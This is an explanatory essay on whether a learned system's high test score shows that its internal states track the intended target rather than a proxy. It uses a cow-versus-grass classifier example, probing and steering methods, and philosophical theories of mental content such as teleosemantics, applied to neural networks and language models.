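# Whether High Task Performance Shows That a Learned System's Internal States Track the Intended Target

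## What the question asks

A learned system, such as an image classifier or a language model, gets its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. People judge learned systems mainly by *performance*, which is success on a task or test, measured from the outputs alone. Performance scores are easy to obtain and compare, but they don't show how the system produced its answers. The designer or tester normally wants an internal state to follow some quantity, called the *target*, such as the position on a board or the truth of a statement. A *proxy* is a different quantity that agrees with the target in most cases, so a system that follows the proxy also scores well. To *track* a quantity, a state must change when the quantity changes and stay fixed when it does not, including in cases outside the test. Psychologists know a version of this problem as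 construct validity, the question of whether a test score reflects the trait it is supposed to measure. Su and Zhang (2026) apply the idea to machine-learning benchmarks in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a system must say whether each of 1,000 test photographs contains a cow. The target is the presence of a cow. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so grass is a proxy. Of the photographs, 490 show a cow on grass, 490 show neither cow nor grass, ten show a cow on a beach, and ten show an empty meadow. The target and the proxy therefore match on 980 photographs and differ on the other 20, which are called the *disagreement cases*.

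System A detects grass perfectly and ignores cows. It scores 980 out of 1,000. System B detects cows but makes a random error on 2% of items, so it also scores about 980, usually within four or five points. A's 20 mistakes are exactly the disagreement cases, the photographs of beach cows and empty meadows. B's mistakes are scattered, averaging 19.6 among the 980 ordinary photographs and 0.4 among the 20 disagreement cases, so B usually gets 19 or all 20 of those cases right.

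A tester who sees only the score wants to know which system produced it. Bayes' theorem gives the answer in a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out in detail:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. Evidence affects the odds between the two hypotheses only through this ratio. It favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls the Law of Likelihood. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the odds do not change.

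If the evidence is a score of about 98%, say between 970 and 990, system A is certain to score in that range and system B has a probability of about 0.98 of doing so. The likelihood ratio of B to A is therefore about 0.98 to 1, which is nearly even. A tester who initially thought B three times as likely as A would now think it about 2.95 times as likely. An exact score of 980 would favor A by roughly 11 to 1, since A always gets that score and B gets it in only about 9% of runs, but this ratio depends on A being a flawless grass detector and on the tester knowing exactly how many photographs pair cows with grass. If A and B tracked their own quantities with the same error rate, every ordinary photograph would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and even a million more would not help the tester distinguish between them.

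Suppose the tester looks at the 20 disagreement cases separately and finds that the system got none of them right. This result is certain under A, but under B it requires 20 independent errors, which has a probability of 0.02 to the twentieth power, or about one in 10^34. The likelihood ratio, which was nearly 1, is now about 10^34 in favour of A, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. Had the system got 19 right, A would be refuted, because a perfect grass detector gets all 20 wrong. Perfection is a strong assumption, so suppose instead that A errs once in every thousand photographs. Each correct answer on a disagreement case then multiplies the odds for B by 980, and each wrong answer divides them by about 50. Ratios from independent items multiply, so three correct answers in a row raise the odds for B nearly a billionfold, and a very small part of the test can provide almost all of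 the evidence.

The calculation, however, compares only the hypotheses on the tester's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some alternative nobody has thought of may fit the evidence better than any under consideration. A system C that responds to four-legged outlines would also get the beach cows and the empty meadows right, so evidence favoring B over A doesn't rule out C. To construct a disagreement case, the tester must first think of the particular proxy it is meant to test.

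Tests with this structure are not hard to find. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which the solver must infer, from a few worked examples, a rule about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This rule fitted the worked examples and would have fitted the puzzle's other test items, but it would fail on close variants where the bottom shape does not have the lowest density.

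In that puzzle the proxy and the target were *aliased*, meaning they had the same value in every available case, so no one could tell from the data which one the solver was following. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what language models represent while deciding between options, had the same problem before any measurements were taken. Its intended target was the final state of the branch the model did not choose. In all 300 pilot worlds, that state corresponded to the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a reader could have identified it from that number without knowing any path. The researchers replaced the target with an intermediate state on the same branch. Their audit then found that the new target also had a proxy, because a program with access to the map could work backwards to it from the smallest reward.

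### Activations, probes and steering

If the outputs do not settle the question, researchers can examine the system's internal states. An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. A photograph, for example, enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable constants called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and they are usually what researchers mean by its internal states. Activations vary with the input, while the weights are fixed after training.

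Training typically starts from random weights. The network answers an example, a formula measures how far the answer was from the correct one, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats, often many millions of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error measures how badly the model predicted what came next. The procedure refers to cows, or to any other target, only through the error. If detecting grass reduces the error on the training photographs about as well as detecting cows does, and grass is easier to detect, the network may well learn to detect grass. Aliasing prevents the training algorithm from distinguishing the two for the same reason that it prevents the tester from doing so.

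A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. To probe for cows, for example, they run the network on labeled photographs, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple formula to them, often a weighted sum plus a constant, meant to give high numbers for cows and low numbers for everything else. If the formula also works on photographs not used to fit it, the presence of a cow is *decodable* from that layer.

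A common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher number to a randomly chosen photograph with a cow than to a randomly chosen photograph without one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so a probe at 0.1 would score 0.9 if its sign were flipped. System A's grass detector, treated as a detector of cows, has an AUROC of 0.98 on the whole test. On the 20 disagreement cases its AUROC is 0, because it ranks every empty meadow above every cow on a beach. Like an ordinary test score, an AUROC is only as informative as the cases used to compute it.

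Probes read activations without changing them. In *steering*, a researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) of matching length to the activations at some layer while the network is running. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a popular way to do this. The researcher averages the activations over inputs of one kind, subtracts the average over inputs of the opposite kind, and adds some multiple of the difference. This can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. Steering is one form of *intervention*, a deliberate change to internal activations to see how the output changes.

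### Four claims

With these tools in hand, one can distinguish four claims that often travel together under phrases like "the model understands cows":

1. The system performs well. It gives the right answer on 98% of the photographs.
2. The target is decodable from it. A probe can recover from the activations whether there is a cow.
3. The system uses that information. Its answers depend on it.
4. Some state represents the target. The state has the presence of a cow as its *content*, so that it is correct when there is a cow and mistaken when there is none.

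Performance does not settle any of the other three. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs can run quite different computations, with one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. Su and Zhang examined AeroIntent, a benchmark in which systems identify the intent behind a drone's flight. It is meant to test whether a system picks up relative motion. When Su and Zhang trained their own classifiers on its data, one using the drone's appearance scored 0.66 and one using the path of the box around the drone scored 0.41. We would expect this result if systems did well by recognising particular flight programs and static features of the scene. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody altered the motion itself to see whether the answers changed, and Su and Zhang rate their own evidence about behaviour as weak.

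Su and Zhang give a short proof that a system need not use information that can be decoded from its internal state. They imagine a system whose state consists of two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and whose answer depends only on whether Z is positive. A probe can read M perfectly, but setting M to any value leaves the answer unchanged, so the system does not use M. Real networks also carry information that they seem not to use, though it takes interventions to find this out.

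A failed probe is just as easy to misread. Suppose the state holds only the square of M, where M is as likely to be negative as positive. The state then carries information about M's size, but no probe can recover its sign. Su and Zhang list three possible reasons for a failed probe: the information may be missing, the probe may lack the power to extract it, or the researchers may have had too few examples to detect it. The third reason concerns the experiment rather than the network. On AeroIntent, their readout of motion reached a correlation of only 0.08, but with their data they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or higher, so the probe could have missed substantial information about motion.

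A system can also use a state that does not represent the intended target. In system A, steering the state that responds to grass upwards changes the answer from "no cow" to "cow". A researcher who had only looked at cows on grass might report having found the network's cow representation, supported by a successful probe and a successful intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which is whether a component affects the output, from causal role, which is what the component does. Establishing a component's role requires a definite hypothesis about it and an experiment in which rival hypotheses predict different results.

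The word "representation" adds to the confusion because different fields use it to make different claims. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four properties: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that other parts of the system could use, and those parts may actually use it. Computer scientists often call any layer of a network a representation of its input, which requires only that the layer carry information about the input. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Philosophers tend to require more, partly because information alone can't explain how a representation could be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but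 the wearer still reaches for the wrong place.

Harding, as paraphrased in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and misrepresentation is possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition and objects to tying representation to a single task. Philosophers have several competing theories of what fixes the content of a state. Claim 4 requires some account of this, and no test score, probe or intervention provides one by itself.

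### When the test is the proxy

So far the proxy has been inside the system. The test had the right answer for every photograph, but system A reached most of those answers by tracking something other than cows. A separate problem is that a test can itself be a proxy for some wider goal. System B does track cows in ordinary photographs, but it may be useless to a farmer who wants to count cattle from 200 metres up.

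Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls a test sound if every output that passes it also meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. In his example, the goal is a program that computes some function correctly on every input, and the test checks it on a few of those inputs. Any correct program passes, so the test is complete. It is not sound, because a program that stores the tested answers in a table and returns wrong answers for other inputs also passes. The success rate on the test minus the success rate on the goal equals the rate of false passes minus the rate of false fails. These two kinds of error can cancel, so a test can have the same success rate as the goal and still pass the wrong outputs.

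The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the concern is that the system relies on a proxy, the tester can keep the test and examine the disagreement cases more closely. If the test is at fault, examining its scores more closely may make things worse. Suppose annotators had labelled the 1,000 photographs by glancing at the background, marking each empty meadow "cow" and each cow on a beach "no cow". System A would then score a perfect 1,000, while System B, which tracks cows, would score about 961.

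## What fixes what an internal state represents

When system A calls an empty meadow a cow, its answer is wrong, but it is less clear whether its internal state is wrong too. The state is mistaken if it means "there is a cow" but correct if it means "there is grass", in which case the error arises only when the network turns the state into an answer. Choosing between these readings requires a theory of content, which determines what a state represents and therefore when it is in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys the main candidates. Most of them come from work on animals and people, and philosophers have long used the example of a frog to debate them.

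A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Near a pond, most such things are flies, which the frog eats, but a drifting black speck triggers the same response. The state in the frog's visual system that triggers the tongue might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. When the speck drifts by, the state is mistaken if it represents a fly or food, but correct if it represents a small dark moving thing.

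### Causes and information

Under the simplest rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, a state R represents the presence of an F if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. Jerry Fodor pointed out that this rule leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. The fox has caused a type of belief that cats usually cause, so under the rule that type of belief can't mean "there is a cat". It must mean something like "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement joined by "or". Likewise, the frog's state would mean "a fly or a speck or anything else that sets it off", so the frog could never be wrong.

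Fodor's own solution was to rank the causes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate it with zebras. Both zebras and cleverly painted mules cause thoughts of zebras, but the mules do so only because zebras do, and not the other way round. The thought is therefore about zebras, and it is mistaken when a mule causes it. For the frog, this *asymmetric dependence* seems to favour "small dark moving thing", because flies set off the state by being small, dark and moving, while specks would set it off even in a pond without flies.

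In Fred Dretske's information-based account, a state *indicates* a condition if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of the condition given the state is 1. Indication can't be mistaken, because a state that indicates a fly guarantees that there is a fly. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A thing's function here is the effect that explains why evolution, learning or training kept it. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, a representation can be mistaken. Stich describes how learning could supply such a function. At first, an internal state C only indicates some condition F. Conditioning then makes C cause a movement because C indicates F, and from then on C has the function of indicating F.

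Dretske saw a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacteria down into sediment without oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up to where they die. This would be a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Evolution doesn't settle which function they have, because the bacteria can find sediment only by following the field, so selection for indicating one was also selection for indicating the other. Dretske's answer was that a creature's internal states have definite contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, since no fixed list of nearby signals then matches what the state responds to. Philosophers still dispute whether this works.

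Neuroscientists face the same problem when they define representation by information alone. Baker and colleagues describe cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could carry information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a detail of some texture. If carrying information is enough to represent something, the cell plausibly represents all three at once.

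### Looking to the user or to the trigger

According to *teleosemantics*, functions determine what an internal state represents. This allows for error because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The two best-known versions of the theory locate the relevant function in different parts of the animal.

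Ruth Millikan looks at the part that uses the state, which she calls the consumer. Her rule is to find what past consumers did that explains why they survived, and then what had to be true of the world for the signal to help them do it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger there and then. The splash need not be a reliable sign of danger, as long as the two went together often enough for diving to help beavers survive. Papineau applies the same idea to monkey alarm calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016). Monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, and each call is true in the circumstances where the response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that catches prey. It helped ancestral frogs by feeding them,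 and it fed them only when the thing in front of them was food. The state therefore means "frog food here", and the frog is mistaken when it snaps at the speck.

Karen Neander argues that what a state represents depends on what triggers it, because evolution cannot have selected a visual system for a sensitivity it never had. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. On her account, the state therefore means "small dark moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a speck has seen it correctly. Mistakes are still possible, since a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. The visual system also responds to the light that reaches the eye, so Neander has to explain why its states don't represent that light instead. She answers that the system evolved to respond to light as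 a means of responding to objects, so its states represent the objects.

Neander objected that Millikan's rule makes the content too specific. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy fly with a crow nearby, so by that rule the frog's internal state should mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replied that a state can be that specific only if the visual system picks up signals that carry the extra information, and the frog's does not. This reply brings her closer to Neander's view because it limits what the state can mean to what the visual system can detect.

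### Success, and what a representation is aimed at

On Nicholas Shea's account, the content of a system's internal parts comes from the useful relations between those parts and the world that explain how the system succeeds in producing some outcome. The system produces this outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised it. The relation may be a correlation or a *structural correspondence*, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

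Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that for Shea, frogs kept snapping at little black flying things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious, so a frog that catches a speck has failed at its task. This verdict is close to Millikan's, but Shea does not have to divide the frog into a producer and a consumer of signals. That makes his account easier to apply to neural networks, where most layers both receive signals and send them on.

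Robert Cummins thinks many theories of content confuse what a representation represents with what it is supposed to stand for. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he describes a chess program that looks ahead along a line of moves and needs to represent the resulting position. It represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the line. The representation describes the stalemate accurately and is an error only because the program uses it to stand for another position. Cummins calls what a representation is supposed to stand for its target, but *aim* is a safer word here because a designer may have a different target in mind. The aim comes from the job of the mechanism that produced the representation, while the content belongs to the representation itself. Error is a mismatch between the two, which is possible only if they can vary independently.

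Cummins argues that if use alone determined content, a program that always used a representation in a certain way would always be using it correctly. A bad chess program would be a perfect player of "schess", a game whose rules fit whatever the program does. Two chapters of the same book, *More about Error* and the one after it, extend the argument to theories that count only adaptive uses as correct. A trout that treats every black speck as an insect will do well if enough of the specks are insects and few are harmful, so a use can be adaptive without being correct.

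Cummins also distinguishes *forced* errors, where the system has no representation that would have been correct, from *unforced* errors, where it has one but uses another. Someone who has never heard of voles may have no choice but to mistake a vole for a mouse, whereas a zoologist who makes the same mistake has a concept of voles but didn't use it. System A's errors are forced if it has no state that represents cows separately from grass, while System B's random slips are unforced. Better processing might correct B's errors, but A would first have to acquire a state that represents cows.

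Cummins's own rule is that a state's content depends on its structure. He argues that a mental map is useful because its layout matches the terrain, not the reverse. A single on-off state in a frog has too little structure for this rule to determine much about its content. One could still say that the state is aimed at prey, but then the dispute over the frog's function becomes a dispute over the state's aim. Cummins remarks that Dretske's formula comes closer to defining a state's aim than its content.

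### A classifier whose proxy and target coincided

A network might learn from photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every patch of grass has a cow on it. After training, one of its states switches on for grass, whether or not a cow is present, and a final stage turns that state into the answer "cow". When a tester shows the network an empty meadow, the state switches on. The philosophers' rules extend to this case roughly as follows.

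| Theory | What the state means | Is it correct about the empty meadow? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Grass, or anything else that switches it on | Yes, as it always is |
| Fodor | Grass | Yes |
| Dretske | Grass or a cow, since in training it indicated both | No definite answer |
| Millikan | A cow | No |
| Neander | Grass | Yes |
| Shea | A cow | No |
| Cummins | Perhaps grass, but aimed at cows | No, a forced error |

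Under Neander's rule, the state represents grass, because nothing in the network responds to cows as such, and training cannot have kept a response that never occurred. Under Millikan's rule, what the state represents depends on how the final stage uses it. The answer "cow" lowered the error in training because the photographs contained cows, so the state represents cows. Her reply about infected flies does not block this reading, since grass in the training photographs did carry the information that a cow was present. On Cummins's account, a state that means "grass" but whose function is to represent cows misses its target even when a cow is standing on the grass and the answer is correct.

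Training, though, compared the network's answers with labels, not with cows. The labels can naturally be said to stand in for cows if the annotators looked at the animals. But if they only glanced at the background, they chose the label "cow" because of the grass, and even Millikan's rule would seem to imply that the state represents grass. On her theory and Shea's, two networks with identical weights could therefore have states with different contents because the people who labelled their training photographs looked at different things.

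In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) raise a similar problem about an imaginary stop-sign detector. Its training shows only that it responds to some structural property S, which most of the photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. S may be too complicated to express in any human language. With real image classifiers, a few pieces of coloured tape or a layer of pixels too faint to see can change the output. Engineers call this misclassification, which assumes that the detector's output is about stop signs. If the output is about S, the altered image may lack S, and the detector would then be correct.

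One could instead treat the output only as evidence of a stop sign, without assigning it content. Cappelen and Dever are sceptical, because evidence has to be reliable in new cases and training gives no good reason to expect S and stop signs to keep occurring together. Their objection seems too strong for new photographs from the same source, since a tester can check the detector on a random sample of them, but it still applies to photographs from elsewhere.

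### What experiments can settle

Photographs of cows on beaches and of empty meadows will show a tester that the classifier's state varies with grass. Intervening on the state will show whether the classifier's answer depends on it, and retraining the network on altered photographs could show which features of the training data produced the state. Millikan's and Neander's theories fit all of these results equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the theories is 1, however many photographs the tester adds.

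Scientists' working definitions of representation don't remove this limit. A researcher could check the classifier's state for all four properties that Baker and colleagues distinguish, from carrying information to being used, and still not know whether the state misrepresents an empty meadow.

In a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, a behavioural test fails to settle what a brain state represents. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means "no snorf here". Pietroski finds this absurd and proposes a test. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, he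 predicts, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan could accept that prediction and say that the kimu had made a fatal mistake, while Neander would say that they saw red, as they were supposed to.

Other kinds of argument can still favour one theory. Neander and Schulte appeal to the science of vision, which explains how animals represent the surface features of objects before deeper properties, such as being edible. A theory on which the frog's vision represents only food fits badly with that work. Price defends Millikan by considering whether content makes sense of behaviour, and avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose of ascribing content. An engineer who wants to predict the classifier's answer to a new photograph needs to know that its state responds to grass, but this sensitivity does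 not provide the standard that the state must have failed to meet for the answer to count as a perceptual mistake.

### Whether training can stand in for natural selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a network's states functions, even though the network has no ancestors. Weights that reduce the error tend to persist, much as traits that improve fitness do, and the function of an arrangement of weights is its role in reducing the error. The main difference from evolution, in their view, is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They think this difference is irrelevant, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

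Teleosemantics has never derived functions from genes alone. Dretske and Papineau let learning create functions, and Millikan allows them to come from the selection of ideas or from the mechanism that produced a new item. But standard accounts require selection among variants, and training usually makes slight changes to the weights of one network. Training fits better with Garson's looser notion of selection, which requires only that some things persist while others do not, even if nothing reproduces.

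Even if training gives internal states functions, those functions may be too indefinite to settle what the states represent. Fodor imagined a pond where every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. Snapping at flies was then as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so a frog's evolutionary history does not show which of the two its detector is for. This is a case of aliasing, because natural selection, like a test, cannot separate two properties that always occur together.

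Neander described a related problem that arises even without perfect overlap. In her example, a new form of haemoglobin spread among antelopes because it took up more oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where richer pasture helped them survive and breed. All these effects explain why the trait spread, so each is a candidate for its function. The classifier's state has a similar chain. It responded to a green texture and thereby to grass, which raised the score for "cow", which matched the label and lowered the error. Neander's rule picks out an early link and Millikan's a later one, but the training record contains the whole chain. Bergman accepts that the frog's state has no single precise content. He compares this to ordinary vagueness and thinks it is tolerable as long as human beliefs do not have the same problem.

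Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises a more basic doubt about whether history should matter at all. By pure chance, a collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson. He talks just as Davidson would, so no friend could tell them apart. But he has no history of evolution or learning, so on standard versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs or perceptions. The equivalent for a network would be random starting weights that happened to match a trained network's exactly. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different, because copying connects it to the original's history.

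Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is false, just as it was false in 1700 that water could exist without H2O, however natural the thought. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, in which Swampman does not exist. Nanay avoids the problem by defining functions by what would contribute to fitness, without reference to history. Burge objects, conversely, that under teleosemantics too many states count as representations.

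Shea offers a middle course, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recommends for artificial systems. A new Swampman has no settled contents, but he can acquire them once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. This account suits a network during training. A network that got the same weights by chance, and was never trained or put to use, would presumably remain without content, even though its activations, probe results and test scores would match those of the trained network. On a historical theory, then, measurements of a network can't establish what its states represent without knowledge of how it got its weights.

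### Language models

Many language models take in and produce only text. Williams asks whether the states of such a model can represent cities or colours, or only words. He applies Shea's account to structural correspondences, which are easy to find. For instance, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard map of perceived colours. They found a modest match, in which words for similar colours produced similar activations. But words for similar colours may also occur in similar sentences, so the activations could reflect the statistics of language and match the colours only as a side effect.

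Williams therefore sets two requirements. The model's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations in question, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world. To support the first, he cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. They found that at certain layers the model added a particular vector, after which its leading answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added this vector to the model's activations for other countries, "China" tended to change to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the model's ranking. Still, this is some evidence that the relation between the activations affects the answer.

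The second requirement depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people don't hear of it and keep writing "Warsaw". A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw", which is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to predict what people write. On Shea's account, the model's training history determines which task it has.

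During pre-training, the first stage of training, the only feedback is whether the model predicted the next piece of text. Williams concludes that this stabilises a disposition to produce likely text, whatever the facts are. Many models then go through a second stage, in which human reviewers compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the answers the reviewers prefer. Williams notes that this feedback concerns what the answers mean, which makes it more plausible that the model has the task of getting facts right. But in the Polish case, reviewers who had not heard the news would still prefer "Warsaw", so the feedback would reward agreement with the reviewers' beliefs, which usually, but not always, match the facts.

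Goldstein and Levinstein take a more favourable view of pre-training. A model that predicts the text of a physics book may do better if it represents some physics, so training could select for states that track the world as a means of predicting text. This may well explain how such states arise, but it doesn't settle what they represent. Neander's rule for distant objects, for example, excludes from a state's content anything the system responds to only as a means of responding to something else. A frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, so its states are about objects. If a language model tracks the world as a means of predicting text, then by the same reasoning its states seem to be about text.

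Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models improve, their internal states become more alike because they all approach the structure of a single reality. Their evidence is alignment between models, meaning that two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren argue that such alignment can't solve the disjunction problem. Two classifiers that both track grass will agree closely, but their agreement doesn't show that either represents cows. The alignment may also be weaker than it looked. Gröger and colleagues (2026), whom Landau and Keren discuss, showed that larger models offer more chances for accidental similarity. After they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some more local similarities remained.

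### What follows from a high score

Millikan, Papineau and Shea all make success part of what fixes a state's content. For Millikan, the relevant success is the past success of whatever uses the state. For Papineau, a belief is true, roughly, under the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desires behind the action. For Shea, the relevant success is at a task that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. Neander also appeals to past selection, but limits content to what the system can respond to. Success plays no part in Fodor's ranking of causes or Cummins's structural rule.

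If success helps to fix content, a high training score is evidence about what a state means. A classifier that did well in training on labels that tracked cows probably has a state that means "cow". A later test score does not help to fix content unless it leads to more training or affects whether the system stays in use. On this view, it is hard for a state to have been wrong throughout training. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects to the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan on similar grounds.

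Evidence about what a state means does not show that the state is accurate. The grass-following classifier scores 980 on the test of 1,000 photographs. If its state means "cow", the state is correct on 980 photographs and mistaken on 20. If it means "grass", the state is correct on all 1,000, and the 20 wrong answers arise only when the final stage treats grass as a sign of cows. If the tester uses only photographs of cows on beaches and of empty meadows, the score falls to zero. The state's accuracy also falls to zero on Millikan's theory, but it remains perfect on Neander's.

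Cummins objects that defining a state's content partly by the system's success reverses the proper order of explanation. People want to explain a system's success by the accuracy of its states, which they can't do if the states count as accurate because the system succeeded. One reply is that past success fixes the content, while accuracy explains success in new cases. But if new photographs pair cows with grass as the old ones did, the state's response to grass explains the classifier's new successes just as well.

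## Whether a state must be accurate to do its job

Many internal states seem to be useful because they are accurate. A rabbit that mistakes an approaching fox for a bush, for example, doesn't run for its burrow. If states generally help a system by being accurate, then a system that keeps succeeding probably has accurate states. The philosopher Tyler Burge questioned this link in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He accepts that perception is often accurate and that accurate perception usually goes along with benefits to the animal, but he denies that accuracy is a biological function of perception, and he uses this point against teleosemantics.

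### Burge's root mismatch

Burge's argument runs as follows:

1. A trait's biological function lies in its contribution to survival and reproduction, which is a practical benefit.
2. Accuracy is a semantic matter, a relation between a state and what it represents.
3. This relation brings no benefit by itself. The animal benefits only from what the state goes on to cause, which is mainly behaviour.
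4. Natural selection therefore favours states for their useful effects, whether or not the states are accurate.
5. So causing useful behaviour can be a biological function of a state, but representing accurately cannot.

Burge describes a "root mismatch" between errors of representation and failures of biological function. In his view, a predator detector's function is to set off avoidance behaviour, although biologists often say its function is to detect predators. He imagines a rabbit-like animal whose detector often fires when no predator is near. Each time, the animal sprints away, and the exercise makes it stronger and more agile, so it is more likely to escape when a predator does come. The animal's state is inaccurate during a false alarm, but Burge sees no failure of biological function.

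An inaccurate system can serve an animal well, and a very accurate one can serve it badly, as Springle (2019) explains in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*. Burge was partly prompted by Kathleen Akins's argument that the human temperature sense makes a poor thermometer, because it exaggerates some changes and responds more to how the body is being affected than to the temperature outside. Such a sense may still guide action better than a thermometer would. Engineers have also built surveillance cameras that follow a suspect without any processing that identifies what they are following.

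Burge thinks an animal's success shows that its states cause useful behaviour, but we need separate evidence that they are accurate. He finds this evidence in the perceptual constancies, the capacities to perceive an object's size, shape or colour as the same while the light reaching the eye changes. He thinks scientists cannot explain these capacities without treating the visual system as having the job of representing the world accurately.

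Springle doubts that the constancies show this. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that they looked parallel, and they set the cords to spread apart with distance. Cords that really were parallel must therefore have seemed to converge. If vision represents things as they look, it gets such scenes systematically wrong, yet people still find their way down corridors. However, a later review by V. R. Carlson found that the results of size and shape experiments depended on the instructions. People asked how big an object looked often underestimated its size, while people asked how big it really was answered correctly or overestimated it. Errors in how things look may therefore not affect everything the visual system makes available.

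### Helping by being accurate

Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, argues that Burge's conclusion depends on a false premise. Burge infers that accuracy is not a biological function because it does not help an animal by itself. This assumes that a capacity can be a biological function only if it helps by itself. Graham says that feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing might meet that standard, but hardly anything else would. Pumping blood, for example, only moves a fluid. It helps an animal because the blood carries oxygen to muscles, which the animal uses to run from predators and catch food. Burge's standard would therefore imply that pumping blood is not a function of the heart.

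Graham instead counts a capacity as a function if it helps explain how an animal's parts together keep it alive and let it reproduce. A polar bear's white fur matches the snow, which helps the bear eat by hiding it while it stalks prey. Matching the snow is therefore a function of the fur, although such a match would not help an animal in a dark cave. Similarly, seeing a cliff edge accurately helps a walker avoid it, and Graham thinks accuracy counts as a function because of this kind of contribution.

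His answer to the false alarms is that a detector can have two functions, just as a tongue helps with both eating and talking. When it gives a false alarm, the detector succeeds at exercising the animal but fails at indicating danger. It makes sense to separate these functions because either can succeed while the other fails, and because they have different histories of selection, since some ancestors benefited from being fit and some from running at the right moment. The example also doesn't depend on the exercise. In a species that stays fit without sprinting, a false alarm wouldn't provide useful exercise, and the detector's failure would be easy to see.

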